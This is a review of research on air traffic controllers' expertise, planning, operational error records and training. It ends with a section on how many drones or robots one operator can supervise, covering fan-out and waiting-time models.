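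Waiting was far more common in the survey than among the experts in the FAA analysis. Of the 66 en route controllers who answered, 54 said that it was sometimes better to wait, compared with only 8 of 30 from towers and approach control, where controllers have less time. This makes it hard to call waiting a beginner's mistake. A controller who knows how much time is left to act and when to check again can reasonably wait, whereas a novice may wait because they can't think of anything better. Counting how often controllers "wait and see" does not distinguish between these reasons.

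The type of facility might also partly explain the link between experience and acting at once. If the controllers from towers and approach control had served longer on average, they would have raised the experience of the group that never waits. The researchers tested experience and facility type separately, so their results cannot rule this out.

Experienced controllers also tended to say they used the first solution they thought of for a conflict, which fits Klein's account, but the evidence for this link is very weak. The correlation was only .20. The reported p-value was .04, but a correlation that small among the 51 controllers who gave a percentage would normally have a p-value of about .16.

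In the survey, 19 controllers said they act early under very high workload, and 12 said they plan more intensively. But in the simulator's overload problem, the experts cut back on long-term planning. The controllers surveyed may have been describing the period when traffic is still building, or what they think they ought to do.

### Planning aloud for a partner

In *Planning in Air Traffic Control*, Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (2001) got controllers to put their plans into words by dividing the work between two people. A planner looked at problems more than five minutes away and explained a plan to a tactician, who kept aircraft apart and gave the instructions. Because the tactician needed the plan to work, the planner had a practical reason to mention even its obvious parts.

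Twelve certified en route controllers, all instructors at the FAA's academy, took turns as the planner, and the same expert was always the tactician. The planners had been certified for an average of 6.3 years and knew the training airspace. Each worked three scenarios that were busier than a normal sector with two controllers. Two scenarios mainly involved putting arrivals for Dallas/Fort Worth in order. In the third, aircraft crossed one another's paths on direct routes to many destinations. All the teams kept the aircraft separated.

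With the traffic paused at the start, planners first gathered information and then made a plan. In the early part of the arrival scenarios, 72 percent of their remarks just reported facts, such as where an aircraft was going. Once they understood the traffic, they mostly talked about what to do with it. In the crossing scenario there was no clear change, and planners kept alternating between collecting information and making small plans. They also spent more time monitoring aircraft and identifying problems.

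Gronlund and colleagues measured how orderly the planning was by counting cycles, in which planners' remarks moved through three or more different activities, such as monitoring an aircraft, finding a problem and changing the plan. While the traffic was moving, there were no cycles in the arrival scenarios and nine in the crossing scenario. Even experienced controllers therefore planned more piecemeal when the traffic was hard to predict. The crossing scenario differed in both its traffic pattern and direct routes, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

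The 2001 experiment gives some support to the idea that the unfamiliar sector reduced the experts' planning in the FAA analysis, since unfamiliar traffic is also harder to predict. However, the experiment's arrival traffic was predictable because it had one destination, not because the planners knew the individual flights, and the experiment did not compare a familiar sector with an unfamiliar one.

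The planners also left some decisions until later. They would say which aircraft should be first, second and third in line for Dallas/Fort Worth, but name the next three only as a group and decide their order a few minutes later. Controllers can plan far ahead this way without depending on an exact forecast. In the earlier example, a controller could decide to put the fourth aircraft somewhere near the front, then check the wind before choosing its exact place.

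Gronlund and colleagues thought the planners were considering only one plan at a time, although most controllers in the survey said they always tried to have a backup. The survey question was about having an alternative to a particular instruction, while the planners were organizing a whole stream of traffic. Leaving part of a plan open may also work much like a backup, because the controller can adjust the plan without starting again.

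Some changes require a new plan. Halfway through the last scenario, the researchers announced an accident at Dallas/Fort Worth that diverted half of its arrivals to Oklahoma City and half to Houston. The planners gathered information again before making a new plan, but spent less time on it because they already knew the aircraft.

This experiment included no trainees, so it cannot show whether experts plan further ahead than novices. Its method would suit that comparison if the traffic was moving for part of the time. In practice runs that began with moving traffic, planners immediately dealt with the nearest problems until they could work out what to do, so the researchers decided to begin with a pause. Trainees might plan almost as well as experts during a pause but fall behind once the aircraft start moving. If so, the experts' advantage would mainly be that they deal with immediate problems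 quickly enough to have time to plan.

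## Error records: experience, traffic level and mistakes at work

Most simulator runs are short and end without a loss of separation. Real traffic produces enough of these losses to count, so error records are another way to check how controllers cope with heavy traffic and whether experience helps. The FAA has called a loss of separation an operational error when a controller or another part of the air traffic system, rather than the pilot, caused it.

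### US errors in the late 1980s

Since 1984, software at US en route centers has raised an alarm whenever two aircraft on radar get too close. The center then investigates and reports how many aircraft the controller was handling. An investigator also rates the complexity of the traffic from 1 (easy) to 5 (complex). *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control* (Rodgers, 1993) brings together two FAA analyses of these reports. The first covers 2,048 events from 1985 to 1988, a few of which involved an aircraft entering another controller's airspace without approval.

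| Complexity rating | Share of errors | Average number of aircraft | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8% | 4.0 | 1–13 |
| Below average | 17% | 6.0 | 1–17 |
| Average | 39% | 8.7 | 1–25 |
| Above average | 28% | 11.4 | 3–35 |
| Complex | 8% | 14.3 | 5–40 |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors happened in traffic of average or lower complexity, and about three-quarters happened when the controller was handling 11 or fewer aircraft. The National Research Council cites Canadian research that also found errors at low to moderate complexity. These results seem to conflict with the idea that controllers make mistakes because they have too much to do.

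However, the claim that most errors happen in light or moderate traffic depends on counting average traffic with easy traffic. Above-average traffic accounted for 36 percent of errors and below-average traffic for 25 percent. The ratings are also subjective, since one investigator called 13 aircraft easy while another called five complex. Above-average traffic accounted for 53 percent of errors at the Denver center but only 21 percent at Miami, and the reports can't show how much of this gap comes from different rating standards.

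### The base-rate problem

Error counts do not show which traffic level is most dangerous unless we also know how many hours controllers worked at each level (the base-rate problem). Rodgers acknowledges that the US reports did not include those hours.

Suppose several centers have 100 errors in 100,000 hours of work, and the errors are divided between traffic levels as in the US reports. The table shows the risk under two invented divisions of the hours.

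| Complexity | Errors | Hours, case A | Errors per 10,000 hours, case A | Hours, case B | Errors per 10,000 hours, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 25 | 40,000 | 6.3 | 10,000 | 25.0 |
| Average | 39 | 45,000 | 8.7 | 40,000 | 9.8 |
| Above average | 36 | 15,000 | 24.0 | 50,000 | 7.2 |

The error reports would be identical in case A, where an hour of difficult traffic is almost four times as risky as an hour of easy traffic, and in case B, where an easy hour is about three and a half times as risky as a difficult one.

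Case B is less plausible because controllers would have to spend half their time in traffic that investigators consider above average and only a tenth in traffic they consider below average. If controllers spent equal time in each, the risk per hour would be 44 percent higher in above-average traffic.

The risk per hour also doesn't show how well a controller copes, because busier hours have more pairs of aircraft that could conflict. Five aircraft form 10 pairs, and 12 form 66. If these are typical numbers for easy and difficult traffic in case A, the difficult hour has 6.6 times as many pairs but only 3.8 times as many errors. Controllers would then be less likely to let a given pair get too close when they were busy, even though the busy hour was more dangerous overall.

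The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air traffic control services in Canada* reports that, across some 60 airports, the number of incidents from 1985 to 1988 was roughly proportional to the square of the number of aircraft movements. An airport with twice the traffic therefore had about four times as many incidents, or twice as many per flight. The number of possible pairs of aircraft also rises roughly as the square of the traffic, so this is about what we would expect if the risk for each pair stayed the same.

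This is evidence against the idea that heavy traffic is safer, but airports differ in more than traffic. Busy facilities were short of staff, and staffing problems featured in 43 percent of the 217 incidents that investigators reviewed in detail. They identified workload as a factor in only 16 percent. Both findings could be right, because investigators may not be able to tell whether a controller who overlooked an aircraft would have noticed it on a quieter day.

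Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, examined 45 years of research and concluded that national traffic was the most important influence on the number of US errors. Yet as national traffic grew, the number of aircraft in a sector when an error occurred stayed about the same. This may be because supervisors split busy sectors, so more traffic can mean more controllers working rather than more aircraft per controller.

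The base-rate problem also affects claims about when errors happen during a shift. From 1997 to 2000, 35 percent of US errors occurred within 20 minutes of a controller taking over a position. This figure alone doesn't show that controllers are at most risk before they have built up a picture of the traffic, because if everyone worked for exactly an hour at a time, a third of all working time would fall in those 20 minutes. Another analysis described by Schroeder and colleagues found about 15 to 18 percent of errors in each of the first three ten-minute periods, so the first ten minutes seem no worse than the third.

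Gronlund and colleagues cite a finding that 83 percent of en route errors in 1993 involved aircraft changing altitude, which fits the poor recall of climbing aircraft in their memory test. However, two level aircraft at different altitudes can't conflict, so climbing and descending aircraft probably also account for many of the conflicts that controllers prevent. The 83 percent would show that controllers handle altitude changes badly only if a smaller share of the prevented conflicts involved aircraft changing altitude.

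### Changes in reporting

Recorded errors can rise because people report more of them. *What's behind jump in controller errors?* (Spence, 2011) reports that recorded US errors rose 53 percent from 2009 to 2010. Experts told a Senate subcommittee that they didn't know whether controllers had made more errors or just reported them better. AINonline's *DOT Report FAA Controller Operational Errors Increasing* (2013) reports a larger rise at the Southern California approach control facility, from 33 errors in fiscal 2009 to 189 in fiscal 2010. Controllers' skill probably didn't change that much in a year.

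At the time of the 2006 review, towers and approach control facilities still relied on controllers, supervisors and pilots to report errors. This could distort comparisons between trainees and experts, because an instructor sitting alongside sees most of a trainee's mistakes, while a certified controller working alone may be the only person who notices a small one. En route records are more reliable for this comparison because of the automatic alarms.

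Statistical models can partly correct for the base-rate problem. In *Temporal Analysis of Operational Errors at Air Traffic Control Facilities*, Seelhorst and Hansen analyzed daily error counts using Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events. Such a model can adjust for how much traffic each facility handled that day. But a daily total combines busy and quiet hours, so it can't show how much traffic a controller had when an error occurred.

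### Errors and experience

The records offer some evidence that experienced controllers make fewer errors. According to Schroeder and colleagues, several studies found that controllers were more prone to errors in their first five years after certification. A 1995 study estimated that controllers with six years' experience or less were about 30 percent more likely than others to have an error. In en route data from 1997 to 2003, younger controllers with less experience had the highest error rates. However, a 2005 MITRE study concluded that there was too little information to tell whether experience mattered.

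Hours worked are again part of the difficulty. Suppose newer controllers make 40 of 100 errors and experienced controllers make the other 60. If the newer group works only a quarter of the total hours, its error rate per hour is twice that of the experienced group. Comparing errors per controller doesn't fully solve this, because some controllers work more hours than others. The Canadian investigators found that some worked 25 to 28 shifts in 30 days, when the normal schedule was 17 or 18. Controllers with the same years of service can also handle very different amounts of traffic.

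The first analysis in Rodgers compares 21 en route centers rather than individual controllers. Centers with a larger share of certified controllers had fewer errors, after allowing for total traffic and the average complexity when errors occurred. Together, these three measures explained 84 percent of the variation in errors between centers.

Trainees may have made the additional errors at centers with fewer certified controllers, or the certified controllers there may have been overstretched or distracted by instructing. Difficult airspace could also both cause more errors and make trainees take longer to certify. The analysis can therefore show that centers with more certified staff had fewer errors, but not that certification was the reason.

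Schroeder and colleagues describe a memo from the Indianapolis center that attributed a significant share of the center's errors to controllers who were in on-the-job training or had been certified for less than two years. That share fell when the center left more time between certifying people as radar associates and starting their radar training. The extra time as an associate may have helped, but the memo was not a research study and other things may have changed too.

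Experience doesn't account for all the differences in controllers' error records. Of 5,559 people who worked at en route centers throughout a seven-year period, 69 percent had no errors, 21 percent had one and 9 percent had between two and six. If everyone had the same risk and errors occurred independently, with 69 percent error-free, about 25 percent would have had one error and only 5 percent would have had more. Some people therefore had a higher risk than others, perhaps because they were less skilled or worked busier sectors.

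### Adaptation or inattention

If errors rise less steeply than the number of possible conflicts, the likely explanations are that controllers adapt to heavy traffic, as Sperandio described, that their attention lapses in light traffic and leads to more errors there, or both.

Some of the evidence for lapses comes from a laboratory experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, described by the National Research Council, in which students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. They missed about 4 percent of pairs at the same altitude in the first hour and 13 percent in the second. The average time they took to notice the other pairs rose from about 19 seconds to 28. But the students had nothing to do except watch, and the council found no evidence of a significant decline among real controllers within the usual two-hour limit.

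The council also cites research that found many errors at low or modest load late at night and early in the morning. Light traffic may have led to inattention, but the controllers may also have been sleepy.

The timing of errors may be better evidence because each error can be compared with the traffic just before and after it. In the MITRE study, 61 percent of 52 errors happened after traffic had peaked and 30 percent before. The North Dakota students also made the most errors after their busiest period. In both cases, the cause could be either a backlog or relaxing too soon.

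The causes of errors give some support to the idea that controllers adapt. Problems with flight strips or computer entries contributed to 16 percent of errors when controllers had the fewest aircraft for their center, and to 37 percent when they had the most. The experts in the simulator's overload problem also postponed marking their strips. Spending less effort on records may free up time in heavy traffic but make a different kind of mistake more likely. Coordination problems were most common in the lightest and heaviest traffic, where they contributed to 42 percent and 37 percent of errors.

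The second analysis in Rodgers examined how much separation was lost in 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991. About 27 percent of errors in easy traffic were moderately severe, compared with 31 percent in complex traffic, a difference that was not statistically significant. If heavy traffic had left controllers unable to correct their mistakes, we might expect a larger difference. Because the comparison includes only cases where an error occurred, it doesn't require the number of hours worked, but it also can't show whether heavy traffic made errors more likely.

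If adaptation keeps heavy traffic safe, experts' habit of setting aircraft aside may be part of the reason, and trainees should learn it. If lapses in light traffic are the larger problem, the habit could do harm when there is no need to save time. In the earlier attention budget, five aircraft at 6 seconds each take only 30 seconds of every minute. Setting three of them aside would save 15 seconds that the controller doesn't need and make changes in those three harder to notice.

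An expert should therefore set fewer aircraft aside when traffic is light, or check them more often. That may be difficult if years of busy traffic have made the habit automatic. In a 1981 study by Bisseret, cited by the National Research Council, experts were more willing than trainees to intervene when they detected a possible conflict. This is reassuring because setting aircraft aside is safer if the controller acts on the doubtful cases and ignores only the clear ones.

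The error reports record whether the controller knew that an error was developing, but not whether the controller had set an aircraft aside. Controllers knew in only a quarter of the errors, so most errors don't seem to have come from controllers watching a close call and misjudging it. Of the errors that controllers knew were developing, 21 percent were moderately severe, compared with 33 percent of the rest.

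Errors in which all the aircraft were flying level were uncommon (86 cases), but 43 percent were moderately severe, compared with 29 percent for all other combinations. Rodgers suggests that controllers may pay less attention to level aircraft, which a controller might reasonably set aside. But level aircraft also tend to fly faster, so they can lose separation more quickly once something goes wrong.

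Researchers could test these explanations by comparing each error with several error-free moments in the same sector at the same time of day. Schroeder and colleagues recommended collecting baseline data on normal operations for such comparisons. If light traffic was more common before errors than at the error-free moments, it would be a risk in itself. Recordings of radio calls and computer entries could also show how long the controller had gone without dealing with the aircraft involved. An unusually long gap before errors in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic, would suggest that controllers were setting aircraft aside when they had time to check them.

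## Selection, local knowledge and training

Experienced controllers may outperform trainees for three reasons. They may have been unusually suited to the work before they started. They may know their own sector so well that running it takes little effort. Or they may have learned general skills, such as sorting traffic, that would help them in any sector. An academy can look for aptitude in applicants but can't teach it. It can teach local knowledge, though controllers have to learn a new sector whenever they move. Only general skills would be worth teaching to people who will work somewhere else.

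### How drop-out can look like learning

Suppose 100 recruits start training. Twenty can handle 8 aircraft, and four other groups of 20 can handle 10, 12, 14 and 16, so the average is 12. The weakest 40 leave before certification, and the rest learn nothing. The 60 who remain average 14. A researcher who compares them with a new class of recruits will find that certified controllers can handle two more aircraft, and may well attribute the difference to experience.

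If the training does work, and the 60 improve from 14 aircraft to 20, the same comparison shows an advantage of eight aircraft even though they have learned to handle only six more. The error comes from comparing different people, so a larger study would have the same problem. This error affects most of the research on expert controllers, because researchers have usually tested certified controllers and trainees once each, and many recruits never certify.

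A Brazilian experiment shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Air traffic control activity increases attention capacity in air traffic controllers*, Ribas, Martins and colleagues (2010) investigated whether years of stress had damaged controllers' attention. They tested 30 men who controlled traffic at the Recife center and 15 men from the aeronautical information service, who also work shifts but prepare notices and help pilots with flight plans. The table gives the median scores, and higher is better.

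| Test | Controllers, under 10 years | Controllers, 10 years or more | Information staff, under 10 years | Information staff, 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching digits to symbols | 65 | 62 | 60 | 47 |
| Marking target letters | 489 | 480 | 475 | 405 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Adding each number to the one before | 14 | 15 | 9 | 8 |

Controllers generally did better than the information staff, which Ribas and colleagues attribute to constant training and the complexity of the work. But the newer controllers scored about as well as those with ten or more years of experience, and did significantly better at matching digits to symbols. If the job improves attention, it must do so mostly in the early years. It is equally possible that the controllers already had good attention when the center hired them.

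A better argument for an effect of the job is that scores differed less with length of service among controllers. On the digit-symbol test, long-serving controllers scored only 3 points lower than newer controllers, while long-serving information staff scored 13 points lower than their newer colleagues. The long-serving men were also older (30 to 45, compared with 18 to 29), so control work might protect attention against aging. However, controllers whose attention declines may leave the job, which would produce the same pattern. The two groups of information staff were also small, with seven and eight people.

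### The same people before and after training

Testing recruits at the start of training and again later avoids much of this difficulty. In *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies*, Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues (2016) did this with 22 trainees at the Italian controllers' academy in Forlì and 20 university students in Padua. The two test sessions were about 11 months apart for the trainees and about 10 for the students. In between, the trainees practiced with tower simulators and radar displays, while the students continued their ordinary courses.

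The groups were similar in age and scored about the same on a test of abstract reasoning. They also did not differ significantly on four tests of short-term and working memory, before or after training. Experienced controllers' excellent recall of the positions of their aircraft therefore probably doesn't depend on an unusually good general memory, or on early training that improves memory of every kind.

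Other tests measured resistance to distraction. In one, participants had to report the color in which a color name was displayed, which sometimes differed from the color it named. In another, they had to report which way an arrow pointed and ignore which corner of the screen it was in. When the two pieces of information conflicted, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points among trainees and 7.1 points among students. The trainees' advantage did not change significantly with training.

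The last test had two simple tasks, reporting the color of a symbol and reporting its shape. Participants first did each task alone. Then the tasks came in mixed order, and a cue appeared either a second or a tenth of a second before each symbol to show which task to do. People are slower in the mixed part even when the task stays the same from one symbol to the next, because they have to keep both tasks in mind. Psychologists call this extra time the mixing cost. The switching cost is the further delay when the task changes.

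| Measure, in milliseconds | Trainees | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cost, one second to prepare | 106 | 198 |
| Mixing cost, a tenth of a second to prepare | 274 | 327 |
| Fall in switching cost between tests, one second to prepare | −6 | 14 |
| Fall in switching cost between tests, a tenth of a second to prepare | 51 | 25 |

When participants had a second to prepare, the trainees' mixing cost was about half the students'. This difference also did not change significantly between the tests, so Arbula and colleagues conclude that the trainees had the advantage before training began. That is the most reasonable interpretation, although the figures combine both tests, and a study of 42 people could miss a small improvement.

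The trainees did become more accurate over the year. They were no more accurate than the students at first, and the students did not improve significantly. The trainees also got faster at switching between tasks when they had almost no time to prepare. Arbula and colleagues distinguish preparing for a task in advance, which the trainees already did well, from reacting to a task that has just appeared, which they seem to have learned.

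Controller training may account for only part of the trainees' improvement in switching. When they had little time to prepare, the extra time they needed to switch tasks fell by 51 milliseconds. The students' fell by 25 without any controller training, perhaps because they had seen the test before, so the trainees improved by only 26 milliseconds more. The rest of the difference between the groups comes from the trials with a full second to prepare, where the students improved slightly and the trainees did not.

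Some of the results could also be due to chance. The six main analyses of distraction and task switching tested 48 effects that involved a difference between the groups. Six of these effects reached the usual 5 percent significance level, when two or three would be expected to if there were no real differences. At least some of the differences are therefore probably real, but any one of them could be a false positive.

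None of the tests involved aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much these differences would help in a busy sector. A controller who changes tasks 20 times a minute and saves 51 milliseconds each time would gain about one second a minute. Real tasks take longer to resume than color naming, so the saving at work could be larger. But in the earlier attention budget, correctly setting aside one harmless aircraft saved 5 seconds.

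The year of training also ended in the simulator. Many of the skills that distinguish certified controllers may develop in later years, on live traffic, so the study could not detect them.

### Choosing recruits

The Forlì academy had chosen its trainees with tests of verbal and logical skill and group exercises in solving problems and making decisions. Arbula and colleagues think the exercises may have favored people who prepare well for several tasks at once. Such people might also be more likely to apply. Testing rejected applicants would separate the two explanations, because the academy's selection can't explain an advantage that rejected applicants also have.

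Arbula and colleagues suggest that such tests could help academies choose recruits. The largest difference they found between trainees and students was 0.7 standard deviations, in the mixing cost. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen trainee would do better than a randomly chosen student about 69 percent of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. An academy would also need to know whether the test predicts which trainees certify. All 22 trainees in this study had already passed selection.

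Selection cannot fully explain the differences between experts and novices. Controllers have to learn the routes through a sector and the rules for separating aircraft, and better spatial ability did not explain why the Dutch experts ordered arrivals better than novices. Selection probably determines who can learn the job, and perhaps how quickly, but most of what a certified controller knows has to come from training and practice.

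### What controllers lose when they move

Controllers in the FAA's 1992 cognitive task analysis estimated that up to half of the knowledge they use is specific to their sector. This is an opinion, and people may find it hard to judge how much of their knowledge would apply elsewhere. But even a much smaller share would explain why the FAA certifies controllers for one area at a time, since a controller who can run one area safely may not yet know enough to run another.

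Local knowledge saves attention mainly by making it easier to set aircraft aside. In the attention budget, a controller who could set aside eight of fifteen aircraft needed only 50 seconds a minute. Suppose this controller moves to a new sector with identical traffic. In the old sector, they knew that flights on a certain route always descend before reaching the crossing traffic. Without that knowledge in the new sector, they can safely set aside only four aircraft. They now need 70 seconds a minute, 10 more than they have, even though they handle each aircraft as quickly as before.

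The FAA retrains certified controllers who change facilities, which shows that it does not expect their skill to transfer completely. Measuring how much transfers would take data on how well these controllers perform in the new area and how much sooner they certify there than new recruits do.

Some evidence on what transfers comes from experiments in invented sectors. *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of these to decide when researchers can test new equipment on novices. In one, expert controllers and less experienced people guided traffic through a simplified sector with no wind and no radio calls. The experts arranged merging aircraft in a regular pattern, while the others more often sent each aircraft straight to its exit point.

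The experts could not have been relying on knowledge of that sector. They seem to have brought a general habit of putting traffic in order, even though direct routes are usually shorter. A regular pattern makes it easier to treat several aircraft as one group. Expert controllers may therefore save effort by creating groups as well as by recognizing existing ones.

Experts have a smaller advantage when they only have to judge two aircraft. Van Paassen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rantanen and Nunes (2005), who showed experts and non-experts one pair at a time and asked whether the aircraft would conflict. A difference in altitude affected both groups' response times in much the same way. Non-experts took somewhat longer, and their times varied more on difficult pairs at the same altitude. If experts were mainly better at judging single pairs, the gap would probably be larger. Much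 of their advantage may come from finding the pairs that need judging, which participants did not have to do in this experiment.

Experts may lose as much of their advantage when their equipment changes as when they change sectors. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that experts gather information faster only while the display resembles the one they work with, and that they quickly lose this advantage even if the display is only rearranged, though they did not measure the loss. Their argument follows a model by Jens Rasmussen, the engineer who distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based actions. The model divides a task into steps, from noticing that something needs attention to carrying out a response, and experts can often skip from an early step to a familiar response. A new display can remove the cue they rely on to skip steps, or make the familiar response wrong.

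The same authors discuss a more radical change, in which controllers would adjust each flight's whole planned path, including its timing. Software would highlight future losses of separation and show which changes avoid them. Much of what today's controllers know would then matter less, but the authors think experts would probably keep one advantage, their knowledge of what an aircraft can physically do.

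### What to teach

The FAA's cognitive task analysis made three recommendations about general skills. Instructors should teach trainees to see traffic as events, which may involve several aircraft, and to identify aircraft that are not a factor. Trainees should also practice managing their workload in light traffic before they try it in heavy traffic.

Starting with light traffic makes sense because sorting takes attention. Suppose a trainee needs 2 seconds to judge whether an aircraft matters. With five aircraft at 6 seconds each, control takes 30 seconds of every minute and sorting takes 10, leaving 20 spare. With the fifteen aircraft in the earlier example, control takes 50 seconds and sorting takes 30, for a total of 80 even if every judgment is correct. If practice reduces each judgment to half a second, the total falls to 57.5 seconds, which just fits into the minute. A trainee who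 first tries sorting in heavy traffic may therefore find that it makes things worse and give it up.

Light traffic is also when setting aircraft aside helps least, and error records suggest that inattention may already be a problem then. To avoid teaching trainees a habit of ignoring aircraft, instructors could, for example, ask them to name the aircraft that are not a factor but keep checking all of them until traffic builds.

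Copying experts is also risky because they may set an aircraft aside based on their knowledge of how it is likely to behave. A trainee who learns only to set more aircraft aside will be guessing. The 1992 evidence cannot rule this out because it is largely a difference in how often small groups mentioned the strategy. Trainees probably need to learn the strategy together with the knowledge behind it, such as how fast different aircraft climb and where their routes lead.

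Trainees also need to find out when they are wrong. On live traffic, an instructor usually steps in before a bad judgment causes trouble, but in a simulator the traffic can continue so that the trainee sees the result. In the attention budget, a trainee who sets aside three of the seven aircraft that matter, along with those that don't, needs only 35 seconds a minute instead of 50. This trainee will seem calmer and report less workload than one who sorts correctly. A course that rewards low workload therefore has to score missed conflicts as well, or it would favor the more dangerous trainee.

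### Ways to practice

Part-task training means practicing one component of a job separately. If judging a pair of aircraft takes 10 seconds, a trainee can judge 180 pairs in half an hour. An ordinary simulation of the same length would include far fewer pairs that need a careful decision. But such a drill leaves out some of Rasmussen's steps. In Rantanen and Nunes's experiment, participants were shown each new pair, so they didn't have to notice that something needed attention, and they pressed a key instead of giving instructions. A trainee could become excellent at judging pairs this way and still overlook the one dangerous pair in a busy sector.

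Instructors can also adjust the difficulty of full simulations to each trainee. Two trainees might both solve 90 percent of the problems in a scenario with ten aircraft, one easily and the other only by working as hard as possible. An instructor who looks only at the results would move both on to fifteen aircraft. Asking the trainees how hard they worked can show that the second needs more practice with ten, until routine work takes less attention. However, trainees who want to advance have a reason to understate their effort.

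A third method is to show trainees recordings of where experts looked. This could help trainees check the right kind of information first, but a recording does not show why the expert looked there or what they noticed without looking directly at it.

Good instructors combine many methods. At Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, two instructors of a tower-control course taught three related tasks within a month: keeping aircraft apart on the same runway, protecting them from the turbulence behind larger aircraft, and separating aircraft flying under instrument rules. Students first learned the types of aircraft, and with each new task they learned to sort those types into the classes that the rule required. They studied diagrams and traffic problems before class, reviewed the rules with the instructor, and practiced in a simulator.

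The teaching in this course resembles the 1992 advice to teach grouping, because students learned to treat many aircraft as a few kinds that need different spacing. Researchers observed the course and interviewed both instructors and seven students. Nearly half of the interview passages they analyzed were about how students came to understand how the traffic works. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could describe how the instructors taught but couldn't determine whether another method would have worked better.

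### Results at work

A course can make trainees faster or more accurate without increasing the traffic they can safely handle. The Italian study measured reactions to colors and shapes, and the research at Embry-Riddle measured no gain in performance, so neither can show that training raised the point at which controllers saturate. Showing this would require testing trainees with more traffic than they could handle before the course.

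The Indianapolis center's experience comes closer to showing an effect on the job, since its newer controllers' share of errors fell after they began spending longer as radar associates. Radar associates can learn the sector's traffic without having to talk to pilots, so the extra time may build both local knowledge and the habit of looking ahead. However, the newer controllers' share could also have fallen because other controllers made more errors.

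Some of what training provides can be built into the display. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Mercado Velasco and colleagues evaluated a tool that shows which combinations of speed and heading would keep an aircraft clear of surrounding traffic. Novices, intermediates and experts all did better with the tool. Experts worked out their own solution and used the tool to confirm it, which saved them little thinking. Novices and intermediates relied on it to find a solution, and sometimes accepted smaller margins than experts would consider. Where the minimum separation is five miles, the display shows a plan that leaves five and a half as acceptable. But an aircraft at 420 knots covers the extra half mile in about four seconds, and a pilot may take longer than that to begin a turn.

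## Experiments with operators of several drones or robots

A pilot flies the aircraft between a controller's instructions, but a drone or robot relies on its software until the operator returns to it. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends on both the person's skill and how well each machine operates unattended. Robotics researchers use a simple formula to separate these influences, which helps show what training can change.

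### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

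If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator has time to attend to five others in between, so the fan-out is six. In the earlier attention budget, an aircraft that needed 6 seconds of every minute would give a fan-out of ten.

| Situation (invented figures) | Seconds alone | Seconds of attention | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 6 |
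| Operator works twice as fast | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| Drone copes alone for twice as long | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| Operator steps in too early | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Training can shorten interaction time, since a practiced operator finds the right command sooner. Neglect time depends mostly on the machine, but the operator has some influence. A well-chosen instruction may keep a robot busy longer, and an operator who accepts a less direct route can leave the robot alone for longer, much as Sperandio's controllers relaxed their standards. An operator who steps in when the robot would have recovered by itself wastes some of its neglect time.

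Interaction time is hard to measure directly because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how many robots a person can operate and how long each stays active, and calculate interaction time from the equation. If someone keeps six robots active and each runs for 60 seconds per instruction, each instruction must take about 10 seconds. Those 10 seconds include deciding which robot to attend to, so an improvement after training would not show whether people had become faster at giving instructions or better at choosing a robot.

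The formula also treats each robot as a separate job. A seventh drone adds one more job if the drones avoid each other on their own, but if the operator has to keep them apart, it also adds six more pairs that could collide.

### Waiting times

A fan-out of six assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait 10 seconds, and an operator whose minute is already full has no time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions of capacity must include such waits, partly because a vehicle that waits too long could cause the system to fail.

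Vehicles also wait because the operator has not noticed that they need attention. If the operator in the example needs 5 seconds to notice a drone's problem and work out what the drone was doing, each visit takes 15 seconds and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3, so the operator can handle only four drones.

More automation does not necessarily remove this delay. Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated system that used management by exception, in which the operator steps in only to correct problems. This should have reduced the other kinds of waiting, but delays from lost situation awareness still cut the estimated capacity by 36 percent, which would reduce a fan-out of six to 3.8. The 36 percent is the difference between two versions of a model, one with waiting times and one without, and not a count of vehicles that people failed to control.

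Experience might help most with these delays, because a drone operator who learned positions as quickly as certified controllers do would lose less time working out where everything was. But the 36 percent figure does not come from a comparison of experts and novices, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the delay training would remove.

### Practice and video games

Adding vehicles makes the work harder in some experiments. *Effects of Video Game Playing and Training on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Performance* (Feltman, 2014) describes a 2009 study by Liu and colleagues in which performance with four drones differed significantly from performance with one or two. In a 2011 study by Baber and colleagues, going from one vehicle to three significantly increased reported workload, while going from three to five made less difference.

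Experiments that show practice raising the number are much harder to find. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), internet users steered groups of simple simulated robots, for example to push an object through a maze. Those who played repeatedly finished faster, which is direct evidence of a practice effect. However, the researchers recorded times only for successful attempts, and a third of participants played just once. If slower players tended to give up, the average would have improved partly because the faster ones remained, as with the trainees who drop out before certification.

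The researchers chose the number of robots at random, so the shorter times show that people got better at the task, not that they could handle more robots. More robots were not always better in the maze either. There seemed to be an ideal number of robots for the task, perhaps because of the sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles.

Other researchers have asked whether video-game players would make good drone operators. Players may be quicker to switch between tasks and spot targets, and Feltman cites a 2011 paper by McKinley and colleagues to suggest that this could help them operate several drones. Her experiment tested 92 undergraduates on managing resources, tracking, and monitoring systems, using computer tasks that imitate these parts of a pilot's job. Game players did better than non-players on many of the tasks, and trained students did better than untrained ones.

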